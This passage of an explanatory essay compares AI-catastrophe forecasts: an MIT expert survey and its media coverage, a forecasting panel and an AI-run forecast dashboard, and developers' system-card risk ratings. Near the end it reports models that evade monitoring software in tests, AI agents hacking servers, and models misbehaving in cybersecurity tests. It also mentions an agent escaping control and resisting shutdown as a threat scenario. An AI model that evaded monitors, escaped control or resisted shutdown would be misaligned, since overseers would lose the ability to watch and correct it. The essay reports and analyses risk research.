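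The money threshold was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it after a trial with six experts, because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the "severe" level unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls in a gap between two levels.

A bigger difficulty is that each row treats very different harms as equally severe. A leak of two million people's personal data is "severe", and so is a disaster that kills 500,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Any scale that covers both deaths and privacy requires arguable comparisons like these. As a result, "a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe" may mean different things for different risks, and two panellists who gave the same risk the same number may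 have been imagining different disasters.

The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes both a million deaths and the death of everyone. Its probabilities therefore can't be compared with Hubinger's estimate for extinction. The choice of threshold greatly affects the estimates. In earlier forecasting tournaments, which defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

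### The five most severe risks

Panellists answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no further precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and gave all 24 more than a 5 per cent chance. The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

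| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

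"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems that can deceive, hack, design weapons or copy themselves. The harm could come from misuse, an accident or the systems' own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks that use AI. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states, which may lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads inadvertently, since deliberate propaganda had its own category.

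The researchers calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average varied. An interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent shows how much the average might depend on which experts happened to answer. It doesn't show the range of their opinions or a range that probably contains the true risk. The order of the five is uncertain, since 18 per cent lies inside all five intervals.

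The same goes for the count of 18. The interval for false information starts below 10 per cent, which Saeri and colleagues chose as a convenient reference level, and they note that small changes to the rubric could move a risk across it. They describe their figures as averages of belief, not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time, and nobody has checked that for this panel.

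The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), was less cautious, and a heading described the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat such risks as intolerable, and called the findings "a call to arms". This language moves from informing people to mobilising them, and it relies on numbers whose accuracy nobody knows. Still, the argument would hold even if every estimate were ten times too high, because the largest would be about 2 per cent in five years, and no aviation regulator would accept that risk of an accident that killed a million people.

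Mitigations lowered every risk, but five stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent. Power centralisation was at 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment. This list differs from the earlier one. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers, fell by ten points to 7 per cent, and environmental harm joined the list, though only a few dozen people rated it. A government choosing where precautions would help most might therefore start with competitive dynamics, even though they barely stand out among the risks that remain after mitigations.

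Both sets of figures are conditional forecasts. The researchers did not ask the panel how likely either scenario was, so neither 21.5 nor 12 per cent is its estimate of what will happen. They described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

### Equal scores with different tails

Three of the risks have a mean severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6 to 21.5 per cent. This can happen because the researchers calculate the mean by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by its probability and adding up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* works through an example with a mean of 2.55, shown in the middle row below. The other two rows are invented hazards with the same mean.

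| Hazard | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, no tail | 10% | 35% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 2.55 |
| MIT FutureTech's example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 |
| Invented, long tail | 40% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 20% | 2.55 |

The first hazard never causes a catastrophe, while the last has a one-in-five chance of causing one. MIT FutureTech's chart plots the mean against the chance of at least "substantial" harm. This second measure makes the comparison more misleading, because it is 55 per cent for the first hazard and only 45 per cent for the last. The hazard most likely to cause a catastrophe would therefore appear lowest on the chart.

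Each step on the scale adds one point, but the steps represent very different increases in harm. Going from "minor" to "substantial" may mean a single death, while going from "severe" to "catastrophic" may mean millions. In the first section's invented forecast, the worst outcome accounted for 99 per cent of the expected deaths. On the panel's scale, a catastrophe accounts for less than a third of the score for dangerous capabilities (5 × 0.215, or 1.08 out of 3.49).

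Excluding the catastrophic level from the scores shows how much harm the panel expected if there was no catastrophe. The average across the other four levels is about 3.1 for dangerous capabilities, close to "substantial", and about 3.2 for false information. So the panel thought false information would do slightly more harm without a catastrophe, but that dangerous capabilities were much more likely to end in one. Their overall scores, 3.44 and 3.49, are nearly identical.

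Ranking the risks by mean severity also gives a different order from ranking them by chance of catastrophe. The panel gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe and governance failure about 14 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 12.8 per cent for false information, but neither risk is among the five with the highest mean severity. A reader who assumes that those five are the most likely to be catastrophic will overlook misalignment, the risk closest to the one Hubinger was worried about.

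Full distributions avoid these problems, though 24 of them are a lot to take in. Even these distributions are averages across the panel, so they hide disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues report was greatest about the tails. Experts' typical scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The five percentages in the table add up to 89.9, but this sum is the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two of the catastrophes can both happen.

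Out of 1,000 equally likely versions of the five years, dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe in 215, weapons and cyberattacks in 210, power centralisation in 180, competitive dynamics in 166 and false information in 128. If no version has catastrophes from more than one of these risks, 899 versions contain a catastrophe. The total could be as low as 215 if the other four risks cause catastrophes only in versions where dangerous capabilities also do.

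If the risks are *independent*, one catastrophe makes another neither more nor less likely, and the result falls between these extremes. The chance of avoiding all five is then 0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.834 × 0.872, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 21.5% | 12.8% |
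| Independent | 63% | About 0.02% |
| No overlap | 89.9% | 0% |

All three rows agree with the published figures, and in each the expected number of catastrophes is about 0.9. The low total in the first row is less comforting than it looks, because bunching the catastrophes together leaves more futures with none but makes futures with several far more common. Someone worried about whether society could recover might prefer the second row, despite its higher total.

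The panel's risks almost certainly overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the same disaster may be counted twice. Competitive dynamics is hardly a separate hazard. In the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Os perigos mais urgentes da IA, segundo o MIT* (2026), Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, described it as an instrumental risk that creates other risks. This overlap suggests that the chance of at least one of these five is below 63 per cent, but it doesn't show how far below. The survey also covered 19 other risks. If the 18 risks above the line were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent.

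The survey can't settle the matter, because nobody asked the panel for a joint probability and a different group of people rated each risk. The researchers said in the press release that readers should not combine the figures into one. The profile is compatible with many totals, and choosing one would require information the survey did not collect about how the risks are connected.

### How the profile became a headline figure

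Two days after that warning, the University of Queensland (2026) published a news item in which the survey's co-author Michael Noetel said that experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" within five years. This is true, but the survey supports a higher minimum. Ten per cent was the threshold that 18 separate risks each passed, and if one of them stands at 21.5 per cent, the overall probability of a catastrophic outcome can't be lower than that.

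The American news site Axios then covered the survey twice in four days. On 24 July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with the figures for pragmatic mitigations, reporting a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons. It added that without mitigation the chances exceeded 20 per cent. The word "another" suggests that the two figures can be added together, although the risks overlap. Because the column was about engineered pandemics, the numbers looked like the odds of a deadly pathogen. Nobody had asked the panel for those odds, and a sufficiently costly cyberattack would also have counted as a catastrophe.

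The second article, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), appeared on 27 July. Its opening gave a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The full definition, which included financial and intangible harms, came several paragraphs later. The panel had rated the chance of a catastrophe, which the opening blurred with the chance that AI would acquire a capability. For two separate risks of about 21 per cent each, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 21.5 to 42.5 per cent.

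Axios also said that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but it listed the five with the highest mean severity, which left out misalignment. It reported that the chances remained above 10 per cent with mitigations. This was true of three of the five, but competitive dynamics had fallen to 7 per cent and false information was no longer above 10 per cent.

The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (29 July 2026) continued, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This presents an average probability of 21.5 per cent as a share of people. That average could come from a panel in which everyone says 21.5 per cent, or from one in which about a fifth are certain of catastrophe and the rest rule it out. The article's summary gave roughly the right probability, 20 per cent, but mentioned a million deaths and not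 the money.

The mistake is understandable. On the researchers' own website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* describes the bars of its main chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although panellists divided points among all five levels. The survey also contains an actual percentage of experts that happens to be almost the same. When all the experts picked up to three risks that most concerned them, 21.6 per cent included dangerous capabilities. That question measured concern, which didn't always match severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

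A summary can keep the alternatives without becoming much longer. Exame gave all three parts of the definition and told readers that ranking by expected severity produces a different list from ranking by probability. IDM, an Australian trade site, also gave all three parts, explained the Delphi method and reported that the panel had spread its probability between the catastrophic level and the middle of the scale. None of these outlets tested what readers understood from the articles, so we don't know whether the extra care helped.

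After Coxon's resignation in September, NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* described the danger as "mass casualties or losses exceeding $100 billion" and gave a percentage for each of the five risks. It sorted them by probability, from 21.5 per cent down to 12.8, but still used the list chosen by mean severity. So it left out misalignment, which at about 17 per cent should have been near the middle of the ranking.

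## Forecasts for disasters of different sizes

The MIT survey used a single probability to cover every disaster from a million deaths to the end of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, separates disasters by size. It asks forecasters, for example, how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2050, then repeats the question with other levels of harm and other deadlines. The answers are points on what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve, so a reader can see how fast the probability falls as disasters get bigger.

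### Superforecasters and the expert panel

Some of the Institute's forecasters are superforecasters. Most of them earned the label by finishing in the top 2 per cent in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The superforecasters' record comes from geopolitical questions with short deadlines, so we can't tell from it whether they are good at predicting catastrophes decades away.

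In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared 80 superforecasters with 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to Hadshar. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

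The tournament's successor is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and sends its members new questions every month. Its members are more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about disasters. Like the MIT survey, it measured what people believe and did not test whether anyone understood the results.

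### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The smaller of the wave's two AI disasters was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Forecasters most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or contribute to a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

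The larger disaster was a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over 10 per cent of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers. The panel did not forecast extinction in these questions, so the last row shows only the highest values consistent with the row above it.

| Disaster caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
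|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | – | 62% | – |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Human extinction | At most 0.3% | At most 2% | At most 5% |

In the 2050 column, the median expert gives a 62 per cent chance of a disaster of at least the smaller size and a 2 per cent chance of one of at least the larger size. A journalist could write an alarming headline from the first figure or a reassuring one from the second, and both would be accurate. Adding the probabilities would count the larger disasters twice, because any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 50 people. Subtracting them gives the chance of reaching only the lower threshold, which would be 60 per cent for someone who gave both answers.

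A 62 per cent chance of 50 deaths adds 31 to the expected total, and a 2 per cent chance of 800 million deaths adds 16 million. The less likely disaster therefore accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

The last row follows from logic. If AI kills everyone by 2050, it has also killed more than a tenth of humanity by then, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than the lesser disaster. Hubinger's estimate for extinction therefore conflicts sharply with the panel's median for the lesser disaster. His estimate is more than 10 per cent by 2036, and the panel's median is only 2 per cent by 2050, so he gives the worse outcome at least five times the probability in less than half the time.

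Comparisons like this depend on stating which event each probability refers to. In September the Institute contrasted the panel's figures of 0.3 and 2 per cent with Dario Amodei's 25 per cent. Like others before it, the Institute mistook Amodei's figure for a probability of human extinction.

### What the median hides

The median does not show whether Hubinger would be unusual on the panel, because almost half of the experts could have given 10 per cent or more and the median would still be 2 per cent.

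On other subjects the panel's members disagree widely. After the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51 per cent of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and 49 per cent to each expert's own uncertainty. For instance, they asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81 per cent and another quarter gave one below 30 per cent. The median was 60 per cent, far from the forecasts of either group.

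Disagreement about AI catastrophe can be much wider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Well-informed people can therefore discuss the evidence at length and still differ by a factor of more than 150. The gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. A median across both groups would depend largely on how many people the organisers invited from each.

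The medians in the table may also not match any single expert's set of answers, because the expert who gave the median answer for the 50-death event may not be the one who gave it for the catastrophe. Publishing the 10th and 90th percentiles beside each median would show how much the experts disagree.

### Slow and rapid progress

The panel also forecast the larger catastrophe under two assumptions about how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

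| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters reasoned that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

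Readers can combine these conditional forecasts with their own views about AI progress. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 3 per cent (half of 1 plus half of 5). Someone certain of rapid progress would put it at 5 per cent. Readers can't adjust a single overall figure in this way, because it already includes the panel's opinion about progress.

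That opinion is hard to determine. In the first wave, in 2025, panel members forecast what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched the world. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute first published as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. In the wave before the disaster questions, the Institute asked the panel when rapid progress would arrive, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

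Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* acknowledges that AI did better on benchmarks than participants in the 2022 tournament had predicted. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a more recent miss, a forecast in summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts consulted for the blog see these misses as one large correlated error that may not recur. Even so, readers have good reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel seems to have.

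A conditional forecast can be correct even if the condition doesn't cause the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election, which might be correct only because a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also be one where governments have decided not to regulate AI, and the lack of regulation could account for some of the extra risk. So a minister couldn't infer from the table that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth.

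The format is most useful when people can check the condition. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3 per cent, according to the study's abstract. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached several stated abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those yearly risks would come to about 3 and 14 per cent. Anyone can check part of the condition by giving a model the virology test.

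### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on a general index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

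The dashboard covers catastrophes from any cause, catastrophes caused by AI, and AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity. It also tracks cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI systems. Its forecasts cover dates from six months ahead to 2100. The Institute uses machines partly because people would be exhausted by filling in so many combinations of hazard, size and date every week.

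The dashboard shows the forecasts of four models and their median. These are the medians from 10 September beside the human experts' medians from May and June.

| Death of at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

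The models estimated a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in the 12 months after the launch. Their estimate of the risk by 2050 was three times the experts' figure. The models had access to later news, including that summer's hack of Hugging Face's servers by AI agents, but this can't explain much of the gap unless one hack is strong evidence about the next 24 years.

Here too, the forecasts differed more than the median shows. For 2050 they ranged from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6 per cent is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both were between roughly 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, and Opus 5 was well below the other three. The mean of all four would have been just over 5 per cent.

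Because the forecasts change weekly, anyone who quotes one should give its date. In a column later in September, Harford described the dashboard's 2050 figure for AI as less than 5 per cent. It was 6 per cent at the launch. The models' forecasts might have changed in the meantime, but a reader can't tell from the column.

The dashboard also has a conditional forecast. The models predicted the best AI system's score on the ability index in March 2027, then estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if that score were at the 75th percentile of their predictions. This condition multiplied the estimated risk by 1.42, which would raise 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

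The reason to take these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting. The Institute says this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available, and it calls its forecasts for different policies preliminary. ForecastBench can't measure how well a model predicts events in 2050, because nobody will know the answers for decades. Astral Codex Ten says nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters are reliable in several areas, including conditional, causal and long-term questions and questions about AI progress. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 combines a distant deadline with a guess about AI progress, so it depends on two of these unproven abilities.

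The four models come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text, so their forecasts aren't independent either. When they search the web, they may also find the panel's forecasts or Hubinger's post. The dashboard is still valuable as a public record of forecasts with fixed definitions, and people will eventually be able to check the ones for small harms and near dates. Until then, the decimal place in "12.3 per cent" suggests more precision than anyone can justify.

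### Lives and money in the thresholds

Most of these thresholds can be reached in more than one way. The panel's smaller event requires 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. One of AIRO's thresholds is 100,000 deaths, an equivalent amount of illness, or $220 billion of damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his co-authors defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. He says they chose these figures because some laws on advanced AI use similar ones. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković to call a disaster a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

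Dividing the money by the deaths shows how differently these definitions balance the two.

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Casper, terrorist attack | 50, or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| AIRO, one of several | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
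| MIT survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The panel and the MIT survey both used a threshold of $100 billion, but the panel paired it with 50 deaths and the survey with a million. The crash of one large airliner would be enough to meet the panel's threshold for deaths, whereas few disasters in history have cost $100 billion. So the 62 per cent is probably mostly a forecast about deaths. In the MIT survey, the financial threshold probably matters more, because $100 billion of damage is much easier to imagine than a million deaths.

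The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The panel's experts gave the smaller event a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it did, it would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031. Yet respondents to the MIT survey gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and nearly any single disaster that met the survey's definition through deaths or financial losses would also count as the panel's smaller event. The MIT survey included intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, and assumed that nobody would take further precautions. These differences might account for the gap, or one group might be more worried than the other.

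Thresholds can also describe harms that have no death toll. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies only China and Russia as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that at least four of the ten largest will be classified this way by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that at least five will be.

A precise definition makes a forecast checkable, but it can exclude events that readers would expect it to cover. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

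### Whether small disasters help to predict large ones

People can observe smaller losses, and Harford suggests that these "might well tell us something about larger risks". If he is right, a few years of observing the smaller losses in the upper rows of the table would help settle the argument about the larger ones in the lower rows.

This kind of reasoning works well when the same process causes disasters of every size and there is a long record of them. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a natural pandemic that kills over a million people. Four had begun in the previous hundred years, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS, which suggests a 33.5 per cent chance of another in any ten-year period. Members of the group started from this history and gave probabilities from 10 to 30 per cent, with a combined estimate of 22 per cent. Their estimates differed by a factor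 of only three, compared with 150 on AI.

Cybercrime is a similar case. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. These forecasts extrapolate from past losses of the same kind, and we can check them against each year's figures. But the total is the sum of many separate frauds, so even if it doubled again, we would learn little about the chance of a single attack shutting down a continent's power supply.

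Without a record of large disasters, someone might extend the trend from small ones. A disaster that kills 800 million people is about seven tenfold steps larger than one that kills 50, which the panel gave a 62 per cent chance. If each step halved the probability, the chance of the larger disaster would be about 0.4 per cent. If each step left 70 per cent of the probability, the chance would be nearly 5 per cent, about eleven times as high. A few years of small accidents could hardly distinguish between those two rates of decline.

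The rate of decline can also vary. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001 per cent chance of causing extinction. The probability fell 100-fold for one tenfold increase in deaths, from a tenth of humanity to all of it. In the 2026 panel's forecasts for 2050, it fell only 31-fold over seven such steps. The forecasters and deadlines were different, but the contrast suggests that people don't see extinction as just a larger ordinary accident. Killing the last survivors in remote places is much harder than killing most people in cities.

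The main reason to distrust such extrapolation is that a takeover by a superintelligence would have a different mechanism from smaller disasters. The panel expected most smaller events to come from faulty infrastructure and cyberattacks. A takeover would require a kind of system that doesn't yet exist, and data on software errors in power stations would not show how that system would behave. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separated risks that recur every year from those that arise from a single event, such as an invention. A year without a disaster is some evidence of safety from a recurring risk, but the years before superintelligence is invented provide almost no evidence about a risk that begins with its invention.

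In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were most and least worried about AI disagreed greatly about extinction but agreed to a surprising extent on 45 questions about the nearer future. If both groups expect the same events over the next few years, we can't use those events to tell which group is right about extinction. To address this, the later collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most.

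Small disasters can also change the probability of large ones. Some of the panel's forecasters thought that warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Casper hopes that his team's work will help people respond to a first AI-enabled attack in time to prevent a second or third. An accident that killed 50 people would be evidence that AI systems were more dangerous than many had assumed, but the chance of a catastrophe might fall if the accident led to effective regulation. The cause of the accident would matter more than the number of deaths. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control and evaded attempts to shut it down would be much stronger evidence about the risk of losing control of AI than 50 deaths from a badly tested hospital system, even if the agent killed nobody.

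## Separate danger ratings in developers' and government reports

Surveys and dashboards forecast what AI as a whole might do, but a company about to release a model needs to know how dangerous that particular model is. The leading developers publish their assessments in *system cards*, technical reports on how they tested a model, what it can do and which safeguards they added. A card contains a risk profile, in which the company rates each hazard dimension with a word or a code rather than a probability.

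### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of danger levels with planned responses. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, well before its models came near those levels, so that it would have a plan when they did. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means doing the research that produces better AI. In each of the three, a model can reach High or the more dangerous level, Critical.

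OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at this level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for a wider audience, described an ability to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step".

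The "Critical" level describes what the model could do with the right tools and access. OpenAI responded to it by strengthening the safeguards, which makes harm less likely but doesn't change the level. The public therefore can't tell from the level alone how much danger remains, and a reader who sees "Critical" in a headline may think a disaster is close.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in self-improvement. If OpenAI published only each model's worst rating, the two would look the same.

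Misalignment is not one of the three tracked categories, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on it, with tests of whether the model deceives users or evades the software that monitors it. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, which a reader would not learn from the levels alone.

### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

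Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, begins with a summary that a patient lay reader could get through. The first difficulty is that Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2" (CB stands for chemical and biological). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two models released three weeks earlier, explains the codes more plainly. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

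The rating is therefore both alarming and reassuring. Anthropic thinks Opus 5.5 could help an amateur make a known weapon, and it sells the model with extra biological safeguards. Its evidence against CB-2 is mostly that Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This comparison is a sensible way to assess a new model every few weeks, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too.

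Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes some of the biological evidence from its card. Anthropic had teams use the model on demanding research tasks, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. thezvi agreed, but asked what result would have changed the company's mind. Without a stated pass mark, readers can't tell how far the results are from the threshold, even though they can see the numbers rising from card to card.

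Other codes are harder to understand. On a summary page, Anthropic writes that "Autonomy threat model 1 is applicable" to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses that label for sabotage by an AI system. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) instead explained "Threat Model 1" as catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, and "Threat Model 2" as smaller hazards. A technology journalist apparently mixed up the labels, so most other readers probably will too.

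The summary of the Opus 5.5 card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a verbal probability with no percentage attached. In June, Anthropic had corrected the summary of an earlier card, which said "low" where the body of the card said "very low". By September it was using "low" deliberately, and it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Without numbers, readers could not tell how much higher "low" was than "very low".

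### A "low" rating and a high estimate for the decade

Hubinger, who estimates the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, works at the company that chose the word "low". The two judgements are about different questions, so the contrast does not mean that either he or the company is being insincere.

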